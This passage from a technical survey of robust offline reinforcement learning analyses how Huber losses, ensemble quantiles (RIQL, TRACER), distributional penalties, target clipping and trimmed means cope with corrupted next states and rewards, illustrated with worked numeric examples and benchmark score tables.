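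The experiments may therefore have used a parameter that lowers the threshold as it increases, whereas the parameter in the formula raises it. Some implementations of this loss take such a parameter, usually called $\sigma$, and set the threshold to $1/\sigma^2$. The listed values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 would then correspond to thresholds of 100, 4, 1 and 0.11. This is only a guess, but checking the loss function in the code could confirm or refute it.

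A value of 1 gives the same threshold either way, and five of the six settings for next states use it, so the uncertainty hardly affects the main scores for next-state corruption. Because of this uncertainty, anyone reusing the other values should try thresholds both well above and well below 1.

### Larger thresholds under shifted dynamics

The more recent *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Huber loss on data whose next states are wrong for a different reason. The learner has a small dataset from the robot it will control and a larger one from a modified robot, for example one with a restricted joint. Transitions from the modified robot are recorded accurately, but their next states can be wrong for the robot the learner will control because the two robots have different dynamics.

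The method, DROCO, trains an ensemble of models on the small dataset to predict next states. For a transition from the modified robot, it lowers the target by an amount that depends on the gap between the value of the recorded next state and the lowest value among the predicted ones. It then applies a Huber loss to these transitions and keeps the squared loss for data from the intended robot. This avoids any bias from the Huber loss on trusted data, but it requires the untrusted records to be identified in advance, and in the corruption benchmark they are not.

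Qiao and colleagues use the standard scaling, and their description of $\delta$ agrees with their formula. They tried thresholds of 5, 10, 30 and 50. On most tasks 30 or 50 worked better, while 5 did worse in their main test. They attribute this to squared loss stabilising training. On eight medium-expert datasets, the Huber loss generally scored higher than squared loss, but it scored slightly lower on two. Policies trained with the Huber loss were also more robust to changes made to the robot at test time.

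A threshold of 30 is much larger than the 1 that Yang and colleagues mostly chose for next states, but both are reasonable because the problems differ. Next states from a modified robot are postures from real trajectories, so their values are less likely to be very wrong, and DROCO's penalty already corrects part of the error. A loss that is quadratic up to 30 therefore loses little accuracy on ordinary records and still limits the worst ones. When a minority of next states are impossible postures, errors well below 30 are also worth suppressing.

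There is no accepted rule for choosing the threshold. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss with Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) notes that researchers often set it heuristically or by search, and that the chosen value may not work for other problems. The paper is about distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates quantiles of the possible returns instead of their mean. It instead derives a generalised loss from a distance between two normal distributions, one representing the noise in the current estimate and the other the noise in the target. Tying the threshold to measured noise would suit corrupted data, provided the outliers do not inflate the noise estimate.

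### Applying the Huber function to an average

A loss can contain the Huber function and still offer no protection against a wrong next state. Much depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. RIQL applies it to the TD error $x$ of each record and then averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\delta(x)\mid s,a\big].$$

Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, propose the mean Huber Bellman error, which averages first:

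$$\ell_\delta\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid s,a]\big).$$

The average TD error inside the brackets is the Bellman error. In the ten-target example with an outlier at −98, this loss is smallest when $q$ equals the mean of the targets, 80.2, as is the squared loss, while the RIQL version gives 99.89. Patterson and colleagues point out that when values are stored in a table, the squared, absolute and Huber versions of the Bellman error all have the same solution, the true expected return. With corrupted data, that solution would be the expected return under the corrupted transition frequencies.

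Patterson and colleagues' Huber loss addresses a different problem. When a network cannot represent all values accurately, squared loss makes it fit the few states with the largest errors at the expense of the rest. They compared the best solutions under each loss on small problems with linear value functions. In a two-state problem where the learner could not tell the states apart, minimizing the squared Bellman error led to a value error about twenty times as large as minimizing the Huber version did. In another problem, where the first state had a 1 percent chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1,000, the Huber version was slightly better. On two ordinary random walks, squared error was slightly better.

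The difference between the two losses narrows when each state-action pair occurs once, because the average over a pair is then its single target. In that case, the mean Huber Bellman error could also limit how much a corrupted record affects the rest of the network. However, the algorithm estimates the average with an additional learned function, which smooths over neighbouring records and may mix the outlier back into the average. Patterson and colleagues did not test corrupted datasets, so the loss's performance on them is unknown.

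Patterson and colleagues also identify a gap in the theory of the more common version, which applies the Huber function to individual TD errors and takes its targets from a periodically updated network. These updates do not minimise any known fixed loss, and where they converge was an open question as of 2022. RIQL's updates have the same structure. Evidence from clean online tasks is mixed. Patterson and colleagues cite early successes with limiting TD errors, but also a later comparison over more tasks that found no consistent benefit.

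### Learning values by classification

Another way to limit the pull of an outlier is to turn regression into classification. The learner divides the range of possible values into bins with centres $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the network outputs a probability $p_k$ for each bin. Its value estimate is the mean, $\sum_k p_k z_k$. A target becomes a distribution $t_1,\dots,t_K$ too, for example by splitting its weight between the two nearest bins. Training minimises the cross-entropy

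$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_k\log p_k.$$

If a softmax produces the predicted probabilities $p_k$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the softmax's $k$-th input is $p_k-t_k$, where $t_k$ is the target probability. This derivative always lies between −1 and 1, so no target can produce an enormous gradient at the softmax inputs. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) argues that cross-entropy losses help deep value learning mainly because they cope better with noisy and shifting targets.

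However, a bounded gradient does not guarantee a robust estimate. For ten records with the same input, cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted distribution is the average of the ten target distributions. Suppose the bins cover the range from 0 to 100, nine targets fall in the top bin, and an outlier at −98 or −989 goes into the lowest bin. The network learns a probability of 0.9 for 100 and 0.1 for 0, so its estimate is 90. This is much better than −8.9, the mean of the targets with the second outlier, but only because the bins have a limited range. If they reached down to −1,000, the estimate with that outlier would be about −9.

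The fixed range would also keep estimates from growing without bound. IQL would need a similar limit on $V$, which it trains with a separate loss. The range has to include every correct value, and within it a wrong next state can still turn the best value into the worst.

The learned distribution contains more information than its mean. In this example, its median is 100, the answer that an absolute loss would give, and the small probability at 0 shows that some record disagrees with the others. Value-learning methods normally discard both and keep only the mean. An easy experiment on the existing benchmark would test whether the median helps with corrupted next states. The caveat for the Huber loss also applies here, since a network that memorises each record would put all the probability on the wrong bin.

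## Quantiles over several value estimates

The Huber loss limits how much one wrong target can change a Q-function. Another approach trains several Q-functions on the same records and treats their disagreement as a sign of unreliable data. IQL already uses a simple form of this, clipped double Q-learning, which trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller output. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced the technique to stop online agents from overestimating the value of the actions they prefer.

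### The smaller of two outputs

For any two numbers, the smaller one is their average minus half the gap between them:

$$\min(Q_1,Q_2)=\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}-\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}.$$

Taking the minimum therefore leaves the value estimate unchanged where the networks agree and lowers it a lot where they disagree. Half the gap between their estimates is a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to steer training towards actions whose values are better known.

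If both outputs have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the average penalty is $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$, which is $0.56\sigma$ for independent errors and $0.18\sigma$ when $\rho = 0.9$. The 2018 paper mentions as a side benefit that the minimum favours states with low-variance estimates. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) adds that a highly correlated pair does not underestimate.

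The two Q-functions in IQL are likely to be correlated, because they are trained on the same records with the same target $r+\gamma V(s')$ and differ mainly in their random starting weights. If both fit a wrong target exactly, they give the same wrong value, and taking the minimum adds no penalty. The minimum can penalize a wrong record only if the networks fit it differently, for example because the record is inconsistent with its neighbours.

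Yang and colleagues tested whether the minimum helps by comparing IQL with a version that has a single Q-function, on Hopper and Walker2d. The single-Q version did notably worse under most kinds of corruption. They explain that the values of corrupted records are usually more uncertain, so taking the minimum lowers them and gives those records less influence on the policy. With corrupted next states, however, the single-Q version did better. On Hopper, the average Q-value of standard IQL diverged downwards during training.

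### How a small penalty accumulates

Suppose that taking the minimum lowers $V$ by $b$ in every state. Like any error that recurs at every backup, the penalty adds up, and the total drop in $Q$ is

$$\gamma b+\gamma^2b+\gamma^3b+\dots=\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma},$$

or $99b$ at $\gamma=0.99$. For an agent that earns 3 at every step, with a correct value of 300, this gives:

| Penalty $b$ at each backup | Drop in $Q$ | Learned $Q$ |
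|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 290.1 |
| 1 | 99 | 201 |
| 3 | 297 | 3 |

Here $b$ is the net penalty. The expectile loss raises $V$ when a state has several actions of different value, which offsets some of the effect.

The penalties do harm when they differ between states, whereas a uniform drop would leave the policy almost unchanged. If one action leads into a region where $b$ is 0.1 and another into a region where it is 0.2, this difference alone puts their Q-values 9.9 apart. At $\beta=3$, a gap of that size determines which action the policy imitates.

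A constant $b$ also cannot explain a runaway, because the values stop falling at $99b$ below the correct level. A runaway requires a penalty that grows as the values fall, which is plausible if networks with larger outputs also disagree by more. Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty is 2 percent of the size of the value. Positive estimates then settle at 34 instead of 100. The penalty makes negative estimates more negative, and any that start below about −102 fall without limit.

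Something must first push the estimates that low, and a few extreme targets from corrupted next states could do it. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who attribute the runaway to taking the minimum across Q-functions when the targets are heavy-tailed. Their comparison changes only the number of Q-functions, so it is good evidence that the minimum contributes to the collapse on Hopper. It does not show that the heavy tail is also a cause, since consistently undervaluing corrupted next states could start the same runaway.

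### The quantile Q estimator

RIQL keeps the idea of a penalty but makes it adjustable. It trains $K$ Q-functions and uses their $\alpha$-quantile, $Q_\alpha$, the value below which a share $\alpha$ of the outputs should lie. With only a handful of outputs, this needs an interpolation rule. Sort them as $Q_{(1)}\le\dots\le Q_{(K)}$ and compute the position

$$p=\alpha(K-1)+1.$$

If $p$ is a whole number, $Q_\alpha$ is the output at that position. Otherwise, with $i$ the whole part of $p$,

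$$Q_\alpha=Q_{(i)}+(p-i)\,\big(Q_{(i+1)}-Q_{(i)}\big).$$

Setting $K=2$ and $\alpha=0$ gives back the minimum of two.

Suppose five networks output 100, 98, 95, 60 and −40 for the same state and action. The last column shows the effect of changing the lowest output to −4,000.

| Estimate | Position | Lowest output −40 | Lowest output −4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ($\alpha=0$) | 1 | −40 | −4,000 |
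| $\alpha=0.1$ | 1.4 | 0 | −2,376 |
| $\alpha=0.25$ | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Median ($\alpha=0.5$) | 3 | 95 | 95 |
| Mean | – | 62.6 | −729.4 |

With five networks, the $\alpha=0.25$ quantile does not depend on how low the lowest output is, and the median does not depend on how low the lowest two are. The $\alpha=0.1$ quantile still depends on the lowest output, but less than the minimum does.

To relate the quantile to a penalty, Yang and colleagues use a standard approximation for normally distributed outputs with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

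$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\alpha]\approx m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)(K-1)+0.625}{K+0.25}\right)\sigma.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so the estimate is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The approximation applies at whole-number positions. For other positions, the multiples in the table below are interpolated in the same way as the outputs.

| $K$ | $\alpha$ | Multiple of $\sigma$ subtracted | Stray low outputs tolerated |
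|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (as in IQL) | 0.59 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

On well-behaved outputs, the quantile of five networks at $\alpha=0.25$ is nearly as pessimistic as the minimum of two, and at $\alpha=0.1$ it is more pessimistic. The quantile at 0.25 differs from the minimum mainly when one network is far off, and the normal approximation is poor in that case. For the five outputs above, the approximation gives about 33 at $\alpha=0.25$, but the actual quantile is 60.

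Earlier ensemble methods such as EDAC also penalise disagreement, but they apply the penalty to actions missing from the data, whereas RIQL applies it to the recorded data. Yang and colleagues plotted the penalty, $m-Q_\alpha$, separately for corrupted and clean records. It was larger for the corrupted records and grew with a larger $K$ or a smaller $\alpha$. The networks therefore disagree more about corrupted records, even though they share targets.

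### One quantile, two uses

RIQL trains each Q-function with its own Huber loss, using the same target $r+\gamma V(s')$ for all of them. It then uses the quantile $Q_\alpha(s,a)$ in place of $Q(s,a)$ in the expectile loss for $V$ and in the policy's imitation weights.

The quantile filters the records that the policy imitates. If the five outputs above belong to a record whose state has $V(s)=95$, the median gives an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1. At $\alpha=0.25$ the advantage is −35 and the weight is practically zero, so the policy no longer imitates that record. Much smaller disagreements among the outputs also matter, because at $\beta=3$ lowering $Q_\alpha$ by 1 reduces the weight to 5 percent of what it was.

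The same penalty in the loss for $V$ enters the targets of earlier transitions and accumulates. If the record is the only one near its state, choosing $\alpha=0.25$ instead of the median lowers $V(s)$ by 35 and the preceding target by 34.65.

The quantile should help most with corrupted states and actions, because these spoil the pair that the policy imitates, and the filter should drop such records. It should help less with corrupted rewards and next states, because these leave the pair intact, and dropping the record throws away a valid example.

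Yang and colleagues found this pattern in their ablation of RIQL. The downward drift alone would not predict it, because the drift was a problem only with corrupted next states, and the quantile's benefit was also small when rewards were corrupted.

The RIQL ablation without the quantile estimator restores clipped double Q-learning and keeps the Huber loss. Under next-state corruption, taking the minimum of two Q-values harms IQL, but replacing that minimum with the quantile estimator made relatively little difference in RIQL. This is likely because the Huber loss already prevents the extreme values that start the decline in value estimates.

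RIQL uses the same $\alpha$ in the loss for $V$ and in the policy weights, although the two call for different values under next-state corruption. A median in the loss for $V$ would avoid the drift, while a lower quantile in the policy weights could still filter out dubious records. The lower quantile would reduce the advantages on average, but a uniform shift only multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Using separate values would add no training time, but none of the papers discussed here tests this.

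### Choosing K and α

Yang and colleagues studied both settings on Hopper and Walker2d with all four elements corrupted at a rate of 0.2. With five networks, $\alpha=0.1$ scored best. With $\alpha$ held at 0.1, five networks were best or nearly best on both robots. The number of networks mattered more on Walker2d, where more networks did better, and $\alpha$ mattered more on Hopper. They made five networks the default. The extra networks add little training time, since 1,000 training steps take 9.2 seconds with RIQL and 8.7 with IQL.

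For next-state corruption alone, they advise a slightly larger $\alpha$, such as 0.25, to avoid too much pessimism. Their own tuning often went further. For each setting they chose among 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5:

| Data with corrupted next states | $K$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 5 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 5 | 0.1 |
| Walker2d, random | 3 | 0.25 |
| Walker2d, adversarial | 5 | 0.25 |
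| Hopper, random and adversarial | 5 | 0.5 |
| AntMaze, all four datasets | 3 | 0.5 |

Tuning selected the median in six of these ten settings, compared with four of the thirty settings with corrupted states, actions or rewards. The median applies no systematic penalty, so the ensemble only protects against individual networks with outlying estimates. On Hopper, where IQL fails most completely, the best-performing RIQL therefore gets no pessimism from the quantile. The single-Q comparison on the same robot is consistent with this. But 0.5 was the highest value in the search, so it is unknown whether a mildly optimistic quantile would do better, and with four seeds per setting, some of the selections may be due to chance.

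For Walker2d with random corruption, RIQL uses three networks at $\alpha=0.25$. This quantile is not robust to even one stray output, and its penalty is about a quarter smaller than that of IQL's minimum. RIQL scores 78.2 and IQL 17.7. Such a small change in pessimism is unlikely to account for a gain of 60 points, most of which probably comes from the Huber loss and from normalising the states.

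Results for corrupted states, where the quantile should be most useful, are mixed. Xu and Chen reran RIQL and IQL with the original settings and three seeds. Under adversarial state corruption, RIQL averaged 43.2 over the three robots and IQL 31.1, but under random state corruption RIQL averaged 33.5 and IQL 34.7. In the original benchmark, RIQL also led under random corruption, by 39.4 to 33.5. The largest change was on Hopper, where RIQL's score fell from 62.4 to 44.1. These scores reflect all three of RIQL's changes together, so they don't show that the quantile itself failed.

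### Quantiles of the return

RIQL takes a quantile over several estimates of the same number, the expected return. Distributional reinforcement learning also uses quantiles, but it treats the return as random and learns the quantiles of its distribution. If an action earns 0 half the time and 100 otherwise, the 0.25-quantile of its return is 0 and the 0.75-quantile is 100, no matter how much data is available. Five ordinary Q-functions trained well on enough data would all output 50 for that action, so every quantile over them would be 50.

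To learn the $\tau$-quantile of the targets, quantile regression minimises

$$\rho_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,|u|,\qquad u=\text{target}-\text{estimate}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a quantile level, not IQL's expectile parameter. Each target above the estimate pulls it up with a force of $\tau$, and each target below pulls it down with a force of $1-\tau$, regardless of distance. The forces balance when a share $\tau$ of the targets lies below the estimate. Most methods replace $|u|$ with a Huber function, which smooths the loss near zero. According to *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss with Interpretable Parameter Adjustment*, they commonly fix the Huber threshold at 1. In that paper's financial hedging task, the best threshold was about 2, and it could be estimated from the measured noise without a search.

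Averaging the learned quantiles loses their robustness, as averaging the bins does in value learning by classification. If 32 evenly spaced quantiles are learned from the ten targets used before, nine at 100 and one at −989, three quantiles settle at −989 and the other 29 at 100. Only the lowest three are sensitive to the outlier's size, but the average of all 32 is −2.1, close to the ordinary mean of −8.9. Corrupted next states can produce such outliers, which end up in the tails of the learned distribution.

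### TRACER

TRACER, the method of Yang, Wang and colleagues, combines both kinds of quantile. It trains an ensemble of networks, usually five, and each outputs quantiles of the return for a given state, action and reward. For a transition, TRACER draws 32 quantile levels at random and applies the quantile Huber loss to

$$r+\gamma Z^{\tau'}(s')-D^{\tau}(s,a,r),$$

where $D^\tau$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the return after the action and $Z^{\tau'}$ is a quantile of the return from the next state. At each level, it then takes the $\alpha$-quantile over the ensemble, as RIQL does, and trains $Z$ on the result with an expectile loss. The policy uses the same weighted imitation as IQL, with the return quantiles combined into a single value.

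TRACER also trains networks to reconstruct a record's state, action and reward, each from the other elements and the predicted return. It then replaces one element with its reconstruction and trains the return distribution to stay the same. If one element is wrong, the return estimate can then use information from the other two.

The other addition is a weight of $1/\exp(H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted return distribution. A uniform distribution of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, so its weight is $1/w$, and a distribution twice as wide gets half the weight. Corrupted records tend to have higher entropy, so they get less weight.

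Neither addition deals directly with a wrong next state. TRACER reconstructs $s$, $a$ and $r$ but not $s'$, which enters only through $Z(s')$ in the target. In the published equations, the entropy weight multiplies the reconstruction losses and not the TD loss that contains the wrong target. The scores under single corruptions are what one would expect from this:

| Corrupted next states | RIQL | TRACER |
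|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| Walker2d, random | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Hopper, random | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Walker2d, adversarial | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 65.7 | 61.1 |

All the differences are within the noise. Both methods also use a Huber threshold and an ensemble quantile, so the comparison suggests that learning the full return distribution adds little protection against corrupted next states.

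TRACER's gain appears when all four elements are corrupted, each at a rate of 0.3, which leaves only 24 percent of the records intact. TRACER then averages 24.5 over the three robots and both attack types, compared with 20.3 for RIQL and 16.0 for behaviour cloning. The gap is much wider on medium-expert data with the same random corruption, where TRACER scores 55.5 on Hopper and 47.0 on Walker2d, and RIQL scores 3.9 and 23.6. On Hopper medium-replay, the gap is large at a corruption rate of 0.1 (79.6 against 43.9) and small at 0.5 (19.7 against 15.6).

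To find the source of the gain, Yang, Wang and colleagues also ran RIQL with return quantiles but without the reconstruction part. TRACER did better than this hybrid on Walker2d with everything corrupted at once. In a separate comparison, the entropy weight also improved the results. Both tests used simultaneous corruption, so they don't show whether reconstruction or the entropy weight matters when only the next states are corrupted.

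The Huber threshold seems to matter in TRACER. A small threshold brings the loss close to pure quantile regression. On Hopper with random next-state corruption, TRACER scored 52.6 and 57.5 at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, and about 45 at both 0.5 and 1. These runs used only two seeds, and the score at 0.1 has a standard error of 13. TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per 1,000 steps, about twice as long as RIQL.

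### More pessimism in the tails

More recent work combines the two kinds of quantile differently. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that data determine some return quantiles much better than others. For a state-action pair with $n$ records, they bound the error of the $\tau$-quantile by a quantity proportional to

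$$\frac{1}{f(z_\tau)\sqrt{n}},$$

where $f(z_\tau)$ is the probability density of the return at (or very near) that quantile. In the tails the density is low and the possible error is large. An earlier method, CODAC, lowers all the return quantiles of an action by the same amount, which is too much in the middle if it is enough in the tails.

Their method trains ten networks and measures how much they disagree about each return quantile. The target for quantile $j$ is

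$$r+\gamma\,\hat\mu_j(s',a')-\beta\,\hat\sigma_j(s,a),$$

with $\hat\mu_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j$ the mean and standard deviation over the networks. (Here $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism.) On a simulated inventory problem, with data from an expert mixed with data from a random policy, this outperformed CODAC over ten seeds.

They also prove that if every penalty is $\phi$, the penalties accumulate and lower each return quantile by $\phi+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\phi$, which is $100\phi$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Penalties accumulate the same way in clipped double Q-learning, so separating the quantiles targets the penalty better but doesn't remove the downward drift.

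Iwaki and Osogami assume that the recorded transitions are genuine samples, and they did not test corrupted data. With wrong next states, the design could make the value estimates worse. The wrong outcomes would sit in the tails of the learned distribution, where the networks disagree most, and the penalty would push the lower tail down even further. This would lower the action value, which is the average over all quantiles and all networks. A version for corrupted data might instead leave the tails out of the average.

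## Clipping, trimming and down-weighting targets

Huber losses and quantile estimators leave targets unchanged and limit their influence. A learner can also correct an impossible target before training on it, or give doubtful records less weight.

### Three operations called clipping

Clipping a number to a range moves it to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, clipping −98 to the range from 0 to 100 gives 0. Value-learning programs can clip at three points.

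Target clipping replaces the target with $\mathrm{clip}(r+\gamma V(s'),\,L,\,U)$, where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest returns the task allows. TD-error clipping keeps the target but limits the error $x=r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)$ to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ in the gradient. Gradient-norm clipping acts on the average gradient $g$ of a whole batch and shrinks it to length $G$ if it is longer:

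$$g\;\leftarrow\;g\cdot\min\!\big(1,\;G/\lVert g\rVert\big).$$

TD-error clipping is the Huber loss under another name. Under squared loss a record pulls on the estimate with a force of $2x$, and after clipping the force is

$$2\,\mathrm{clip}(x,-\delta,\delta)=2\delta\,\ell_\delta'(x),$$

the Huber gradient times a constant. A program that instead clips $x$ first and then squares it has a loss that is flat beyond $\delta$, so records with large errors exert no pull at all. That removes outliers, but at the start of training, with $Q$ near 0 and clean targets near 100, it removes the clean records too.

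Target clipping does not limit the pull in this way. If the estimate is 100, a target clipped to 0 still has an error of −100 and pulls with full force. Gradient-norm clipping multiplies the whole gradient by a positive number, so the gradient is zero at the same place as before. The table shows the fit to the ten targets used earlier, nine at 100 and one far too low, when all ten are in one batch:

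| Operation | Outlier at −98 | Outlier at −989 |
|---|---|---|
| None (squared loss) | 80.2 | −8.9 |
| Target clipped to 0–100 | 90 | 90 |
| TD error clipped to ±1 | 99.89 | 99.89 |
| Gradient norm clipped | 80.2 | −8.9 |

In a batch of 256, gradient-norm clipping scales down the clean records together with the corrupted ones. It would limit each record separately, much as TD-error clipping does, only if each batch held a single record. It might still help when enormous errors are rare. If one record in 1,000 has such an error, 23 percent of batches contain at least one, and clipping shortens the steps they cause. It would also keep those batches from inflating Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size. None of the papers discussed here tests gradient-norm clipping on corrupted next states.

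### The range of possible returns

If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the rewards never stop, the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and so

$$L=\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\le\;\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=U.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the range $[L,U]$ is 0 to 100. If the rewards are intact, a target can fall outside this range only when $V(s')$ is already outside it, because $r_{\max}+\gamma U=U$ and $r_{\min}+\gamma L=L$. Clipping changes only targets outside the range, all of which are wrong.

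In the ten-target example, clipping raises the outlier from −98 to 0, which raises the fitted value from 80.2 to 90. If the next state were truly worth 0, the fitted value would be almost the same, at 90.1. Clipping replaces an impossible target with the lowest possible one, so an outlier of −989 or any lower number would also become 0.

This puts an end to runaway growth. Take the one-number model of feedback again, with a reward of 1, a correct value of 100 and 30 percent of next states corrupted, and suppose that rewards elsewhere in the task reach 3, so that the range is 0 to 300. If the network overvalues the corrupted states enough, their targets rise to 300 and stay there. The value $v$ then settles where

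$$v=0.7\,(1+0.99\,v)+0.3\times300,$$

which gives 295.

| $m$ | No clipping | Targets clipped to 0–300 | Huber loss, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 57 |
| 1.02 | 246 | 246 | 143 |
| 1.03 | 917 | 295 | 143 |
| 1.05 | No limit | 295 | 143 |

The clipped estimates are finite but can be almost three times too high. Clipping has no effect in the first two rows because the errors stay within the range. An advantage error of 1.54 can be enough to raise a record's policy weight to its cap, and a range of 300 allows errors nearly two hundred times as large.

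Theory supports the claim about runaway growth, at least for clean data and linear value functions. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) gives an example in which Q-learning diverges from every positive starting point for any discount factor between 5/6 and 1. Adding a target network does not prevent this, but adding truncation, which keeps the estimates within limits, does. The paper attributes the divergence to unbounded approximation errors, which it notes can also occur with neural networks. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* constructs a small offline problem in which a ReLU network's values go to infinity even though the data contain every transition on the optimal paths. Once the target reached the bound, clipping would also stop the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues describe.

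The corruption theorems of Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues assume values within a fixed range, and clipping would bring practice closer to that assumption. (Yang and colleagues set the lower end at 0 although they allow rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, for which it should be $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.)

None of the papers discussed here tests target clipping on data with corrupted next states, so its effect on scores can only be predicted. A floor would stop the downward divergence of IQL's Q-values on Hopper. Clipping should recover much of the lost score if this divergence is the main reason IQL scores 1.3, but it should change little if errors inside the clipping range cause most of the loss. Even if every $Q$ and $V$ sat at the same bound, the score might improve, because all advantages would be 0 and the policy would imitate every record equally, which scores 19.5 on Hopper. The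 experiment takes about one extra line of code, and logging the share of clipped targets would also show how often $V$ leaves the range.

### Choosing the bounds

If the reward limits are unknown, the lowest and highest recorded rewards can be used instead. IQL's correct values are discounted sums of recorded rewards, so they stay within the value range these limits imply, even if the environment sometimes gives higher rewards.

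The substitute fails if the rewards are corrupted as well. A single recorded reward of 30 raises the upper bound to 3,000, and the benchmark's random reward corruption widens the range to roughly [−3,000, 3,000]. Discarding the lowest 1 percent of rewards hardly helps. If true rewards lie between 0 and 3 and 30 percent of them are replaced, the first percentile is still −28. About 15 percent of all rewards are then negative, so a rule would have to discard at least the lowest 15 percent to reach a genuine reward, and on clean data it would discard genuine low rewards. The adversarial reward corruption affects the bounds less. At a scale of 1 it only flips signs, which widens a range of [0, 300] to [−300, 300].

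Terminal states need a different formula. When an episode ends, no next value follows and the target is just $r$. Suppose all rewards lie between 1 and 3. The formula above gives a lower bound of 100, but a Hopper robot that is about to fall, which ends the episode, has a return of only about 1. Clipping its target to 100 would hide most of the cost of falling. If episodes can end, the range has to include the return of one that ends immediately:

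$$L=\min\!\Big(r_{\min},\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\Big),\qquad U=\max\!\Big(r_{\max},\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Knowledge of the task can also narrow the range. In a maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, no return exceeds 1, but the formula gives an upper limit of 100.

Corrupting the next state in a record marked as terminal has no effect on the target, which does not use the next state. The four corruptions in the benchmark leave the terminal flag unchanged. In real logs the flag could also be wrong, and falsely marking a record as terminal would lower a target from 300 to 3. Clipping would not change this target because 3 is within the allowed range.

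### Trimmed means

One range for the whole task is necessarily wide. A trimmed mean finds a separate and usually much narrower range for each state-action pair. In *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it for data with heavy-tailed rewards, in which an adversary has also replaced up to a share $c$ of the rewards and of the next states recorded for each pair. To estimate a mean from $n$ numbers, they

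1. split the numbers into two halves,
2. find a low and a high quantile of the first half, cutting off at each end a share equal to a constant multiple of $c$ plus an allowance that shrinks as $n$ grows,
3. clip the second half to these two quantiles and average it.

Despite the name, this version clips extreme numbers and does not discard them. Suppose the clean numbers have a finite moment of order $1+\nu$, with $0<\nu\le1$ and scale $\sigma$ (the standard deviation if $\nu=1$). If $c$ is below 1/32 and $n$ is large enough, the error is, with probability $1-\eta$, at most

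$$C_1\,\sigma\,c^{\nu/(1+\nu)}+C_2\,\sigma\left(\frac{\ln(8/\eta)}{n}\right)^{\nu/(1+\nu)}.$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates, but the constants are large. For $\nu=1$, $C_1$ is 256, so with 1 percent corruption the first term is 25.6 standard deviations. The result describes how the error scales but can't be used to estimate its size.

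Chen and colleagues trim only the rewards. For next states, they take the plain average of $V(s')$ and widen its margin of error by $cH$, where $c$ is the share of corrupted next states and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and $H$, and the corrupted next states cannot move the average by more than $cH$. The method therefore protects against corrupted next states in the same way as target clipping, by taking an ordinary mean of values from a limited range.

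Trimming the values of next states could do much better in a nearly deterministic simulator. If all clean next states of a state-action pair have the same value, $\sigma$ is 0 and so is the error bound. In a random environment, trimming can also remove genuine rare outcomes. If an action leads to a state worth 0 in 5 percent of cases and to a state worth 100 in the rest, the average is 95, but trimming 10 percent at each end gives 100.

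Their main theorem gives a condition for learning an exactly optimal policy despite the corruption. The total error must be smaller than the action gap, the smallest difference in value between an optimal action and a worse one in any state that an optimal policy visits. For corrupted next states alone and unlimited data, the condition is

$$2cH^2<\text{action gap}.$$

The gap cannot exceed $H$. For $H=100$, the corruption rate would have to be below 0.5 percent even with the largest possible gap, and below 0.005 percent with a gap of 1, but the benchmark's rate is 30 percent.

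The method also assumes a table of states, with many records for each state-action pair. In a continuous state space, a pair usually has only one record, so trimming has no effect. The closest equivalent for a network would be to ignore the records with the largest TD errors in each batch. This might discard corrupted targets, but it might also discard clean records that the network has not learned yet, such as the first successes in a maze.

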